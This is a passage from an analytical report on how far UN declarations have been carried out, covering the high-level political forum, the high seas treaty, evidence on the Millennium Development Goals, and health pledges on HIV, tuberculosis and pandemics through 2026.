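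The talks on the forum's format were due to end in May 2013 but ran until 26 June, IISD reported. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 9 July, according to the United Nations' *In Two Texts, General Assembly Establishes Political Forum to Replace Commission* (2013). The forum first met on 24 September, so governments formally kept the promise on time.

The UN General Assembly's *Format and organizational aspects of the high-level political forum on sustainable development* (2013), better known as resolution 67/290, sets out how the forum works. Ministers meet every year for eight days under the Economic and Social Council, and heads of state and government meet every four years for two days under the Assembly. All UN members can take part, and each meeting ends with a negotiated declaration. Since 2016 governments have also presented reviews of their own progress, which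 the resolution describes as voluntary and "State-led".

The forum can offer "political leadership, guidance and recommendations", but the resolution gives it no power to direct spending or penalise governments that ignore it. It has no secretariat of its own and relies on the UN's economic and social department. A voluntary trust fund, started with the money left in the Commission's fund, helps people from poorer countries attend. The new design addressed the Commission's limited membership and low political rank, but not its lack of authority.

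### What governments report

A government's report to the forum is called a voluntary national review. Twenty-two countries presented one in 2016, and 35 to 47 have done so each year since. By the end of 2024, only Haiti, Myanmar and the United States had never presented one. The total has passed 400, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026). That is about 40 a year, fewer than the old Commission received, but the reviews are much broader than the Commission's reports, which dealt with particular themes.

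Most governments return to present further reviews. In 2026, 36 countries presented reviews, and all 27 that spoke on the first three days of presentations had done so before. Nine were presenting for the second time, 15 for the third, two for the fourth and one, Uruguay, for the fifth. Since nobody can make a government return, many must find the exercise worth the effort. But they may value it as publicity or as a way to attract donors, rather than as a check on their own policies.

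The procedure is much gentler than the Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review. A government presents its own account and answers a few questions, usually within half an hour. The UN doesn't issue a second report for comparison, and other governments make no formal recommendations that it must accept or refuse.

Some governments are frank anyway. In 2026 Switzerland said it was moving too slowly to meet its national targets for 2030. Kiribati reported stagnating poverty rates and a rise in suicides and road casualties. Others were less open. Eight months after a military coup in Guinea-Bissau, its representative was asked about the protection of human rights defenders and the country's disregard of civil society, and replied that all groups there enjoyed freedom of speech.

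In Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summaries of the presentations, governments admit to many problems but often blame conflict, storms, fuel prices or falling aid. These explanations may well be true. Aid from the main donor countries, for example, fell by 23 per cent in 2025. But a government can report such a setback without admitting that it broke a promise, and nobody at the forum has the job of distinguishing setbacks from broken promises.

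The Assembly has had chances to change this. Resolution 67/290 called for a review of the forum's format during the session that ended in September 2019, but governments did not finish it until June 2021. They chose themes for the coming years and adjusted some procedures, but kept the national reviews voluntary and gave the forum no new powers. A 2024 review again dealt mainly with themes and schedules. In July 2026 ministers still only encouraged countries to "consider strengthening follow-up" to their reviews, and Paraguay pointed out that this follow-up was also voluntary.

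### The 2026 session

The forum met in New York from 7 to 15 July 2026. The mood was subdued, partly because the UN was short of money, and the building lacked its usual summit decorations. Delegates heard that 37 per cent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals were on track or making significant progress, while one in seven had fallen below its 2015 starting point.

Resolution 67/290 calls for "every effort" to reach consensus, but governments have voted on parts of the ministers' declaration in each of the last three years. IISD reported that in 2025 they also voted on the whole text, at the request of the United States. The declaration passed 154 to 2, with the United States and Israel against and Paraguay and Iran abstaining, according to UN DESA's *HLPF 2025 Concludes with Ministerial Declaration on Accelerating the SDGs* (2025).

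The main dispute in 2026 was over whether the declaration's section on clean energy should mention the 2023 Dubai climate agreement, which calls on countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, proposed removing the reference from the draft, arguing that the forum should not single out initiatives from the climate talks. The European Union objected that every government had accepted the agreement. Delegates voted to remove the reference. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2026* (2026) records that they then rejected an Israeli proposal to delete a paragraph on conflict and development, and adopted the declaration as a whole without a vote.

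Even so, Israel and Russia formally dissociated themselves from parts of the text, and Japan and Britain distanced themselves from another part. The deletion doesn't affect the Dubai agreement itself, which Brazil, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates said they still supported. But it suggests that the forum can do little as a monitor, because a majority could vote to leave out an existing commitment on clean energy even though clean energy was one of the goals under review.

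### Whether reporting changed policy

Governments often say that their reviews influence policy. Kiribati told the forum's 2026 session that its review informs the national budget and that officials report to the cabinet on follow-up. Brazil, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique said that they use the goals to guide their budgets, which is a claim about the goals rather than the reviews. Italy presented a youth review that it had carried out to follow up on the Pact for the Future, so one summit text had led to more reporting under another.

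Independent research is less encouraging. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), by Frank Biermann and colleagues, assessed more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had changed how governments talk more often than how they legislate or spend. It concluded that the forum had become a place for countries to report and learn from each other but had not provided the leadership its mandate calls for. The studies ran only to early 2021, when many countries had reported just once, so they could have missed slower effects.

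Better statistics are probably the forum's most plausible effect. The share of the goals' indicators for which at least half of countries regularly produced data rose from 35 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent by 2025. A government that has to present figures in New York every few years has a reason to collect them. But the UN also revised the list of indicators during this period, and donors paid for statistical work separately, so the forum can account for only part of the improvement.

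A stronger test is hard to design because almost every country has now reported. Researchers could compare countries that first reported in 2016 with those that waited until 2020 or later, but the most eager countries probably reported first. For now, the forum can fairly be called an operational success, but its effect on national policy is unproven and probably small.

### The group that wrote the Sustainable Development Goals

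Leaders at Rio+20 called for a working group with 30 seats to propose new development goals. They wanted the group in place by the opening of the General Assembly's 67th session, in September 2012, and expected its proposal during the 68th, which ended in September 2014.

Governments missed the first deadline by about four months, largely because too many of them wanted to join the group. They solved this by letting 70 countries share the 30 seats, mostly in pairs and threes. The group finished its list of 17 goals and 169 targets in July 2014, before the second deadline. Leaders adopted the goals almost unchanged in September 2015 as the core of the 2030 Agenda.

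Governments kept this procedural promise almost completely. It also had a clear effect on the UN, because the forum's national reviews, much of the UN's development work and many donors' plans now follow the 17 goals. The Millennium Development Goals were due to expire in 2015, and governments would surely have agreed on some replacement. Without Rio+20, though, UN officials might have drafted it, as they had the earlier goals, and the list would probably have been shorter. None of this shows whether the goals improved people's lives.

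### A treaty for the high seas

The high seas and the deep seabed beyond national waters cover nearly half the planet. In 2012 no treaty gave governments a general way to create protected areas there. An Assembly working group had been discussing the problem since 2006. At Rio many governments wanted to start treaty negotiations at once, but the United States, Russia and a few others resisted. As a compromise, leaders committed to address the issue before the end of the Assembly's 69th session, in September 2015, "including by taking a decision on the development of an international instrument".

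Governments could have kept this promise by deciding against a treaty. In early 2015 the working group instead agreed by consensus to recommend one, as IISD reported, and on 19 June the Assembly decided to develop a legally binding text, according to the United Nations. That was three months before the deadline. The rest took much longer:

| Step | Date | Years after Rio+20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly decides to develop a treaty | June 2015 | 3.0 |
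| Assembly calls a treaty conference | December 2017 | 5.5 |
| Conference adopts the treaty | June 2023 | 11.0 |
| Treaty enters into force | January 2026 | 13.6 |
| First meeting of the parties (planned) | January 2027 | 14.6 |

The conference was originally due to hold its fourth and last session in the first half of 2020, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 February* (2023). The pandemic delayed that session, and negotiators then needed more time to settle how countries would share the benefits of marine genetic material. The treaty that resulted from the non-binding 2012 sentence needed 60 ratifications to become law for its parties. It had 83 parties on the day it took effect, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026), and 100 by 23 September 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

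How much credit Rio+20 deserves is uncertain, because support for a treaty already existed and talks would probably have begun sooner or later. But the deadline evidently shaped the working group's timetable, since the group's recommendation, as published by the United Nations, refers to its task of preparing for the decision due at the 69th session. The deadline also made it harder for reluctant governments to prolong the discussion indefinitely, and may have saved several years.

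The treaty has had little time to affect marine life. The United Nations lists two notices filed under the treaty in 2026 by people planning to collect genetic material from the high seas, so a small part of the system is already working. Protected areas will take longer, because the parties must first agree on rules and institutions at their January meeting.

### Why the forum achieved less

The goals and the treaty each began with a working group that had to produce one proposal or recommendation by a known date, which a body with more authority then had to deal with. The treaty's supporters used the same approach at the next stage. Their 2015 recommendation asked for a preparatory report in 2017 and a decision at the Assembly's 72nd session on holding a conference, and governments met both dates. The forum's work, by contrast, has no end point. Its annual declaration goes into a report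 to the Assembly, and ministers negotiate another the following July.

The treaty also had governments and campaigners who pushed for a particular result for more than a decade. The forum has many supporters too, but fewer who want it to have power over them. In 2013, governments would probably not have agreed by consensus to a forum with authority to judge them or redirect their spending.

A deadline alone was not enough to get another promise in the oceans chapter carried out. Leaders committed to intensify their efforts to meet a 2015 target for restoring fish stocks to healthy levels. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that about a third of assessed stocks were overfished in 2015 and that the share has grown since. Unlike opening treaty talks, restoring fish stocks required governments to limit what their own fleets caught.

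## Goals with numbers: the Millennium Development Goals

The Sustainable Development Goals replaced a shorter list, the Millennium Development Goals, which had a deadline of 2015. The earlier goals are the best test of whether a UN declaration has changed much outside the UN, because they set numerical targets and there are statistics from before and after. Several trends improved after 2000, most clearly child survival in Africa. Researchers disagree about whether the goals contributed, and any contribution was probably small.

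### How the declaration became a list

In September 2000, 147 presidents, prime ministers and monarchs unanimously adopted the Millennium Declaration, according to Clemens, Moss and Kenny in *The Millennium Development Goals, Aid Targets, And The Costs Of Over-Expectations*. Only one of its eight parts is mainly about poverty, but that part sets unusually exact targets, such as halving the share of people living on less than a dollar a day by 2015 and cutting child deaths by two thirds.

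Few of these promises were new. In 1996 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a short list of aid goals that included halving extreme poverty and putting every child in primary school by 2015. The list drew on UN conferences. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, traces many of the targets to meetings of the 1990s, such as the 1990 World Summit for Children, where leaders set ten-year goals for health, nutrition and education.

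Officials from the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD then combined the two lists. Kofi Annan published the result in September 2001, in a "road map" for carrying out the Declaration. The combined list had eight goals, 18 targets and 48 statistical indicators for measuring progress. Leaders had promised to cut child and maternal deaths from "their current rates", but the officials chose 1990 as the starting point. As Friedman notes, 40 per cent of the period had therefore passed before leaders made the promise, and progress in those ten years counted towards the targets.

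In March 2002 governments met in Monterrey, Mexico, to discuss how to pay for development. In their final text, they urged rich countries to make "concrete efforts" to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. The United States and the European Union announced increases in aid. Aid from the main donors rose from 0.22 per cent of their national income in 2001 to a little over 0.3 per cent in 2005.

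The table shows the results for the main targets in developing countries. The poverty and school enrolment figures come from the UN's final count in 2015. The others match those in *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) or the UN estimates it uses.

| Target for 2015 | 1990 | 2015 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the share of people in extreme poverty | 47% | 14% | Met |
| Halve the share who are undernourished | 24% (1991) | 13% | Just missed |
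| Every child completes primary school | 80% enrolled | 91% enrolled | Missed |
| Cut deaths of under-fives by two thirds | 100 per 1,000 births | 47 | Missed |
| Cut maternal deaths by three quarters | 430 per 100,000 births | 239 | Missed |
| Halve the share without improved drinking water | 30% | 11% | Met |
| Halve the share without improved sanitation | 57% | 38% | Missed |

### Comparing progress with the earlier trend

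The results do not show whether the goals helped. McArthur, who had managed the UN's advisory project on the goals, warned in *Seven Million Lives Saved* (2014) that the goals did not necessarily cause the progress made towards them. To get closer to an answer, researchers usually project each country's pre-2000 rate of progress forward to 2015 and compare the projection with what happened.

If 100 of every 1,000 children in a country died before the age of five in 2000, and that rate had been falling by 2 per cent a year, it would have reached about 74 by 2015 at the same pace. If it instead fell by 4 per cent a year, it reached about 54. With a million births a year, that difference of 20 deaths per 1,000 births means roughly 20,000 fewer children died in 2015. Adding up the differences for every year and country gives an estimate of the additional lives saved.

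Those rates are close to the real averages for sub-Saharan countries, which McArthur and Rasmussen put at 2.1 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001 and 4.1 per cent afterwards. But the average for the 1990s as a whole was only 1.15 per cent. If we use that as the earlier pace, the country would have been heading for 84 deaths per 1,000 births, and the estimated number of lives saved in 2015 rises from 20,000 to 30,000, even though the actual number of deaths is the same.

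The choice of baseline matters just as much in the full data. About 17.3 million more children in developing countries survived to the age of five than if the trend from 1990 to 2000 had continued, but only 8.8 million more than if the trend from 1996 to 2001 had. The lower estimate is probably safer, because progress on child survival was exceptionally slow in the early 1990s and some recovery was likely anyway.

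McArthur and Rasmussen added 8.7 million lives for AIDS treatment, 3.1 million for tuberculosis and about half a million for mothers, for a total of 21.0 million to 29.7 million additional lives saved. About two thirds of these were in sub-Saharan Africa, and only a fifth were in China and India. A later version with newer data puts the total at 20.9 million to 30.3 million, according to Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*.

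These totals are less certain than they look. The tuberculosis figure assumes that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 2001 level, and the AIDS figure counts every death that treatment prevented, because there was almost no earlier trend to extend. Many of the statistics are themselves model estimates. For example, the UN first estimated child mortality in developing countries for 2009 at 66 per 1,000 births, then later revised it to 58. Most importantly, the study measures a change in the pace of progress but does not test what caused it, as the paper states.

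The same method gives a rather different picture of success from the targets themselves:

| Subject | Target met? | Difference from the earlier trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child mortality | No | 8.8 to 17.3 million more children survived |
| Primary school | No | 59 to 111 million more people completed it |
| Sanitation | No | 19 million more people had it |
| Hunger | Nearly | 100 to 169 million more people were undernourished |
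| Drinking water | Yes | 99 million fewer people had it |
| Extreme poverty | Yes | 471 to 610 million fewer people were poor |

The world met the water target even though progress slowed slightly, and missed the child mortality target despite much faster progress than before. Judging the goals only by whether targets were met can therefore mislead, since the goals may have helped reduce child mortality and may have changed nothing for water. Progress on water might have slowed much more without the goals, because the last people to get a supply are often the hardest to reach, but there is no direct evidence of this.

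### China and the poverty target

The poverty row needs careful reading because World Bank figures imply that China accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the number of extremely poor people between 1990 and 2013. China's market reforms began in the late 1970s and did not result from a UN summit. Its progress was slightly slower after 2002 than from 1990 to 2002, although faster than in the late 1990s.

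China accounts for only part of the progress. In developing countries other than China and India, extreme poverty fell from about 32 per cent in 1991 to 15 per cent in 2013. By the trend method, faster progress left 254 to 268 million fewer people poor in these countries. But only 36 countries have enough data for a country-by-country comparison. Many poor countries also had much faster economic growth after 2000, which could explain the change even if the goals had no effect.

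### When the acceleration began

Friedman instead asked when each trend changed, since a change before 2001 could not be a result of the Declaration. He fitted a line to each of 19 of the goals' indicators, allowing it to bend or jump once. He tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the point of change and kept the one that fitted best. He then tested whether the change was too large to be due to chance.

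Across all developing countries, progress showed no significant change in pace on ten indicators and slowed on two. It sped up on six in 2000 or earlier, including child mortality and tuberculosis. Only progress on reducing the burden of debt payments sped up later, in 2001, which fits the debt relief that governments were promising around the time of Monterrey. Friedman also tested nine indicators outside the goals, such as crop production and military spending, and found no change in pace for most of them either.

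This is fairly good evidence that the Declaration did not start the acceleration, but weaker evidence that the goals had no effect, since they could have kept an existing acceleration going, as Friedman acknowledges. His data did not cover maternal deaths, hunger or completion of primary school. For AIDS he used the share of people infected, which can rise when treatment works because fewer infected people die. The dates are also less exact than they appear, since many of the yearly figures are interpolations between surveys. In the main version of the test, the trend in child mortality changed in 2000, so an error of a year or two could alter whether the change came before or after the Declaration.

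McArthur and Rasmussen object to judging the goals by the year in which progress sped up. If progress began to speed up in 1997 and then settled at twice its old rate for fifteen years, Friedman's method would give the goals no credit for any of it. The objection is reasonable, but evidence that the goals sustained the new rate is still missing. Both studies are compatible with the possibility that a campaign already gaining momentum in the late 1990s produced both the goals and the progress.

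The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?* describes a study of 129 developing countries, which also found that child deaths fell faster after 2000 but concluded that the goals had not changed the trend across the whole group. The institute, a free-market think tank, was likely to be sceptical of UN targets, much as a former manager of the UN's project was likely to be sympathetic to them.

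### Faster progress or hitting the target

In *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured* (2010), Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Joshua Greenstein argued that most people were assessing the goals wrongly. They saw the goals as political commitments to do more, so they thought the fair test was whether a country's progress had sped up. They compared each country's yearly rate of change before and after the early 2000s.

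Progress sped up in more than half of the world's countries on only five of 24 indicators. On drinking water, 78 per cent of countries had made progress since the early 1990s, but progress had sped up in only 34 per cent. The results were better in sub-Saharan Africa, where progress sped up in at least half of the countries on 16 of the 24 indicators.

The method is simple, and in some ways too harsh. It includes rich countries, which had little room to improve. It also measures most changes in absolute terms, so a country that cut child deaths from 100 per 1,000 to 50, and then to 20, over two equally long periods would count as slowing down. Using percentage changes for child mortality instead raised the share of countries with faster progress from 32 to 51 per cent. The data also mostly stopped around 2007, before many of the health programmes had reached full size. But the method counts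 even a tiny improvement in pace as a success.

The economist William Easterly argued that the way officials had defined the targets made Africa look like a failure. A country that raised school enrolment from 40 to 80 per cent would miss the schooling target, while one that went from 98 to 100 would meet it. Michael Clemens added that 38 countries had enrolment below 80 per cent, and that each would have to improve faster than any country with data had since 1960 to reach even 95 per cent by 2015.

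The complaint is largely justified. Only 12 of 48 African countries met the target on child mortality, although by the more cautious estimate the region accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the additional children who survived. Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart (2013), in *How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged*, found that African countries did better than the global average when judged by their pace of progress. Jan Vandemoortele, who co-chaired the group that drew up the goals, has said that the targets were for the world as a whole and never for individual countries. But the UN kept publishing which regions were "on track", and at the 2005 summit leaders described Africa as the only continent not on track to meet any of the goals.

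### Vaccines, pills and bed nets

If the goals saved lives, they probably did so through health funding. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, began work in 2000. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria paid its first grants in 2003. The United States launched a large AIDS programme that same year and a malaria programme in 2005. These programmes bought products already known to work and could count how many people received them.

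The effect of the programmes is much easier to see than the effect of the goals. In 2000 only seven developing countries, all in Latin America, were treating more than 5 per cent of people with HIV. By 2015 more than 15 million people in developing countries were on treatment. Malaria deaths fell by an average of 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005 and by 5.6 per cent a year from 2005 to 2013, as donors paid for large numbers of insecticide-treated bed nets.

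It is harder to connect the programmes to the Declaration. Gavi started several months before it. The original AIDS target was to halt the spread of the disease and did not mention treatment, which accounts for roughly a third of the additional lives in the overall estimate. Leaders added treatment only in 2005. The link is stronger for malaria, because in 2005 the UN's advisory project on the goals recommended the mass distribution of nets, but a separate partnership had been trying to halve malaria deaths since 1998.

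Economic growth is the main rival explanation. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa shrank slightly each year between 1991 and 2002 and then grew by 3 per cent a year until 2008, according to figures in Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein. That growth must have helped some families to pay for food and medicine. But growth alone doesn't easily explain why the fall in child deaths sped up so much while access to water and sanitation kept improving at nearly the same rate as before. There was nothing for sanitation on the scale of the new funds for health.

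The goals may have made it easier for ministers and campaigners to ask for this money. Even Clemens, a critic of the targets, wrote that they had helped to "reverse the aid declines" of the 1990s, although Friedman's test dates the recovery in aid to 1999. No study has measured the goals' share of the credit. Even a small share would matter, since 5 per cent of the lower estimate is about a million lives.

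### The Sustainable Development Goals

The goals that followed in 2015 have more than nine times as many targets and apply to rich countries as well as poor ones. The evidence on them is weaker and less encouraging. Besides the effects on language already described, Biermann and colleagues found some "isolated normative and institutional reforms", but little evidence that global goals lead directly to changes in national politics.

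Their review covered only about the first five years, and a similar review of the Millennium Development Goals in 2005 would also have found much talk and few people on HIV treatment. But by 2005 the Global Fund and the American AIDS programme were already paying for a rapid expansion of treatment. The newer goals have produced nothing comparable, and aid has fallen sharply.

The UN's latest figure is that 37 per cent of the targets are on track or making significant progress. This is the same kind of score that made the water target look like a success, so it doesn't show whether the goals made a difference. The pandemic also makes a before-and-after comparison much harder than it was for the earlier goals. A country that fell behind in 2020 may still have done better than it would have without the goals, and its trend before 2015 doesn't show whether it did.

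### Whether this could work for a risk that has not struck

Child mortality was unusually well suited to a global target. Millions of children were dying every year, so governments could tell within a few years whether the number was falling. Cheap remedies existed, and donors could see the results of their spending.

A catastrophe that has never happened has no yearly toll to reduce. Suppose that one has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that governments keep a promise that cuts this to half a per cent. The chance of avoiding it for fifteen years rises from 86 to 93 per cent. That gain is well worth having, but its absence over fifteen years would be hardly any evidence that the promise had worked, because that outcome was almost equally likely without the promise.

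Governments would have to count preparations instead, such as laboratories, stockpiles or trained staff. The Millennium Development Goals included some preventive measures of this kind, with indicators for measles vaccination and for children sleeping under bed nets. These indicators were useful because trials and long experience had already shown that vaccines and nets save lives. Preparations for an unprecedented event have not been tested in this way, so a government could meet its target without making its country much safer.

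Governments can sometimes measure the cause of a harm before the harm occurs. One of the goals' indicators was the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments have almost eliminated that use, mostly before the resulting skin cancers could appear. This was due to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty with its own fund for poorer countries, and not to the goals. By then, scientists had already found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so governments were responding to damage they could observe.

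In the Millennium Declaration, leaders resolved to "strive for the elimination of weapons of mass destruction", but the officials who drew up the goals included no target for it. The states that own nuclear weapons were unlikely to accept a numerical target with a deadline. Measurement was not the main obstacle, since warheads are probably easier to count than maternal deaths in countries that don't register births.

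## Pledges made again and again: declarations on health threats

Since 2001, world leaders have adopted General Assembly declarations on HIV, tuberculosis, drug-resistant infections, chronic diseases and pandemics, and returned to each subject at least once. These declarations are the nearest thing to a repeated experiment on whether UN pledges work. The texts are similar, many contain targets with dates, and the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, publish yearly figures to compare with the targets. The experiment is rough because some diseases already had far more money and public attention than others when leaders met.

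Governments came closest to their targets for treating people. They did much worse on preventing infections and, after an early success, on raising money. Their pledges on pandemics have mostly been too vague to score.

| Declaration | Promise | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV, 2001 | Spend $7–10 billion a year in poorer countries | 2005 | Kept: about $8 billion |
| HIV, 2006 | Come close to treating all who need it | 2010 | Missed: just under half treated |
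| HIV, 2011 | 15 million people on treatment | 2015 | Kept: about 17 million |
| HIV, 2011 | Halve sexual transmission | 2015 | Missed by a wide margin |
| HIV, 2016 | 30 million people on treatment | 2020 | Nearly: 27.5 million |
| HIV, 2016 | Fewer than 500,000 new infections a year | 2020 | Missed: 1.5 million |
| HIV, 2021 | 34 million people on treatment | 2025 | 31.6 million at the end of 2024 |
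| HIV, 2021 | Fewer than 370,000 new infections a year | 2025 | 1.3 million in 2024 |
| Tuberculosis, 2018 | Treat 40 million people over five years | 2022 | Missed: 34 million |
| Tuberculosis, 2018 | Preventive treatment for 30 million | 2022 | Missed: 15.5 million |
| Tuberculosis, 2018 | $13 billion a year for services | 2022 | Missed: $5.8 billion |
| Tuberculosis, 2023 | Treat 45 million people over five years | 2027 | About 16.5 million in the first two years |
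| Tuberculosis, 2023 | Preventive treatment for 45 million | 2027 | About 10 million in the first two years |
| Tuberculosis, 2023 | $22 billion a year for services | 2027 | $5.9 billion in 2024 |
| Drug resistance, 2016 | National action plans | None | Most countries have one, but few gave it a budget |
| Drug resistance, 2024 | 10% fewer deaths than in 2019 | 2030 | Not due |
| Chronic diseases, 2011 | Have WHO propose global targets | 2012 | Kept |
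| Chronic diseases, 2025 | 150 million fewer tobacco users | 2030 | Not due |
| Pandemics, 2023 | Finish a treaty (only "encouraged") | May 2024 | A year late, and not yet open for signature |
| Pandemics, 2023 | Hold a review meeting | 2026 | Kept |
| Pandemics, 2026 | Review progress again | 2028–29 session | Not due |

### HIV: treatment and new infections

The first HIV declaration, in June 2001, was unusually successful at raising money. In it, leaders also backed the creation of what became the Global Fund, one of the main sources of the new funding.

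In 2011 leaders set their first global target for HIV treatment, 15 million people by 2015. The number of people on treatment had grown by about 1.4 million in 2010, and at that pace it would have reached 13 or 14 million by the deadline. It reached about 17 million. Cheaper drugs and new medical advice to start treatment earlier would have raised the total anyway, so the target accounts for at most part of the difference.

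Countries fell well short of the promise to halve sexual transmission by the same date. WHO's *Improving international cooperation and multilateral efforts to address global health challenges* (2025) reports that new infections in 2023 were 39 per cent below 2010 and 28 per cent below 2015. Those figures imply that infections by all routes fell only about 15 per cent between 2010 and 2015. Leaders then set a much lower ceiling on new infections for 2020, missed it by a million, and set an even lower one for 2025.

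HIV treatment is easier to deliver on a schedule than prevention. Patients have a strong reason to come, clinics can count them, and donors can buy more pills. To prevent infections, health services have to reach people who aren't yet patients, and some of those most at risk avoid clinics because their country punishes gay sex, sex work or drug use. People on effective treatment also don't pass on HIV through sex, so some of the fall in infections is probably due to the treatment programmes.

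### Tuberculosis: a missed target replaced by a larger one

Leaders held their first UN high-level meeting on tuberculosis in September 2018 and set targets for the five years to 2022. According to WHO's *Reaching the Targets in the Political Declaration* (2023), governments missed nearly all of them. They blamed COVID-19 for much of this, with some justification, as the number of people diagnosed and reported fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. But even if the 2019 figure had held for all five years, the total would have been about 35.5 million, well below the target of 40 million. Governments needed a large improvement, which had barely begun when the pandemic arrived.

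Preventive treatment, a course of drugs that stops a dormant infection from turning into disease, shows how much can depend on whom health services already reach. Leaders set a target of treating 6 million people with HIV, and health services passed it in 2020, two years early. For people aged five and over who lived with a tuberculosis patient, they reached only 10 per cent of the target. People with HIV were often attending clinics that HIV programmes had already funded. Reaching the others meant visiting households and persuading people who felt well to take medicine, and few countries had a programme for that.

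The funding pledge failed most clearly. Leaders had called for at least $13 billion a year by 2022, but funding fell from $6.4 billion in 2018 to $5.8 billion in 2022. Affected countries provided close to 80 per cent of the funding from their own budgets, while international donors gave about $1 billion a year throughout. Spending on research was about half of the promised $2 billion.

When leaders met again in 2023, they expressed regret that they had made "only some progress" and then raised the targets. The UN General Assembly's *Political Declaration on the High-Level Meeting on the Fight Against Tuberculosis* (2023) sets goals of $22 billion a year by 2027 and $35 billion by 2030 for services, and $5 billion for research. The figures for services are estimates of need by the Stop TB Partnership, which campaigns and coordinates work on the disease. No government has to pay a set share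 of the total, so none can be said to have defaulted.

By the end of 2024, two fifths of the way through the new period, health services had delivered about 37 per cent of the promised treatment but only about 22 per cent of the preventive treatment. Annual funding was almost the same as in 2022, so the bigger number in the second declaration evidently did not mean that more money was coming.

### Drug-resistant infections and chronic diseases

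In their 2016 declaration on drug-resistant infections, leaders promised national action plans but set no target for reducing deaths. According to WHO's 2025 report to the Assembly, 186 countries have developed plans. This is limited evidence of the declaration's effect, because WHO's members had already agreed in 2015 to write them. In 2023, only about one country in ten had given its plan a dedicated budget.

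The 2024 declaration is more specific. Leaders set a target of cutting deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019, and asked four international agencies to set up an independent panel on the evidence in 2025. Progress towards the target will be hard to measure because many countries lack the laboratories to identify resistant infections. Researchers therefore estimate the deaths with models, and their range for 2019 ran from about 3.6 million to 6.6 million, so a real fall of 10 per cent could easily go undetected. Follow-up has also been slow. Governments delayed a revised global action plan over wording on technology transfer, according to the campaign group ReAct (2026).

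The UN has held four high-level meetings on chronic diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease, in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2025. At the first, leaders asked WHO to propose targets by the end of 2012, which it did. WHO's members then agreed to cut the risk of dying early from these diseases by a quarter by 2025. By 2019 the risk had fallen by only about a tenth. The 2025 declaration sets new targets for 2030, including 150 million fewer tobacco users and 150 million more people with their blood pressure under control.

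### The pandemic promises of 2023

Pledges on pandemic preparedness are the closest of these to pledges on catastrophic risk. Severe pandemics are rare but could kill millions of people, and governments have to spend money preparing for them in years when none occurs. Leaders held their first high-level meeting on the subject in September 2023, when COVID-19 was still a recent memory.

The first 29 of the 78 numbered paragraphs in the UN General Assembly's *Political Declaration of the United Nations General Assembly High-level Meeting* (2023) mainly recognise problems and reaffirm older texts. The next 47 are presented as actions, but most open with a verb such as "promote" or "strengthen" and contain no number or date. Leaders cited an estimate that pandemic preparedness would cost about $30 billion a year, including a $10 billion gap in outside funding, but promised none of the money.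 Fletcher (2023) reported in *UN High Level Meeting Approves ‘Historic’ but Non-Binding Declaration on Pandemic Preparedness* that critics called the text largely rhetorical, with no real commitments beyond another meeting in 2026.

That criticism is slightly too harsh, because a few other sentences in the declaration can be checked. Leaders encouraged WHO's members to finish negotiating a pandemic treaty and amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. Both were due by May 2024, according to UN News' *Health chief hails ‘historic milestone’ in race to avert next pandemic* (2023). WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024 and the treaty, called the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. Both sets of talks had begun well before the declaration and had their own timetable, so the declaration probably made little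 difference.

Leaders also committed to "adequate and predictable funding" for WHO. In 2025 its members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. But the United States, long its largest funder, left the organisation, and ReAct reports that aid for health fell in 2025 to its 2009 level. WHO as a whole therefore did not get the funding leaders had promised, although some governments kept their commitment.

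### What the promised review found

The firmest commitment in the 2023 declaration was to hold a "comprehensive review" in 2026. Governments fully kept this promise in formal terms. They settled the format on 5 September 2025, days before their own deadline, and held the meeting on 25 September 2026.

The high-level meeting's format left little room for a comprehensive review. Under the UN General Assembly's *Scope, modalities, format and organization of the high-level meeting* (2025), the meeting lasted one day, and each government had three minutes to speak. Two panels of officials and experts met during the speeches.

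In the July draft, leaders recognised "the progress made since 2023" and remained concerned that the world was "still insufficiently prepared", a judgement that stayed in the final text. This general assessment doesn't show which governments had done what they promised.

Outside assessments are more informative, though they don't agree. Early in 2026, according to PreventionWeb, WHO answered both yes and no when asked whether the world was better prepared than before COVID-19. It pointed to advances, including the Pandemic Agreement, but called progress "fragile and uneven". In May, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, was gloomier. It warned in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that a new pandemic would find the world more divided, more indebted and less able to protect people than ten years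 earlier. The board's view probably deserves more weight because WHO was partly judging its own work, but both assessments could be right if rules and tools have improved while money and trust have declined.

Smaller outbreaks partly test preparations for a larger one. ReAct reports that a 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo went undetected for more than a month, and by late July it was the second largest on record. According to Global Issues, four laboratories could process nearly 1,000 samples one month into the response. The response therefore grew quickly once it began, but early detection, which leaders had promised in 2023 to strengthen, failed. One outbreak in a region with armed conflict can't show how the whole world would perform.

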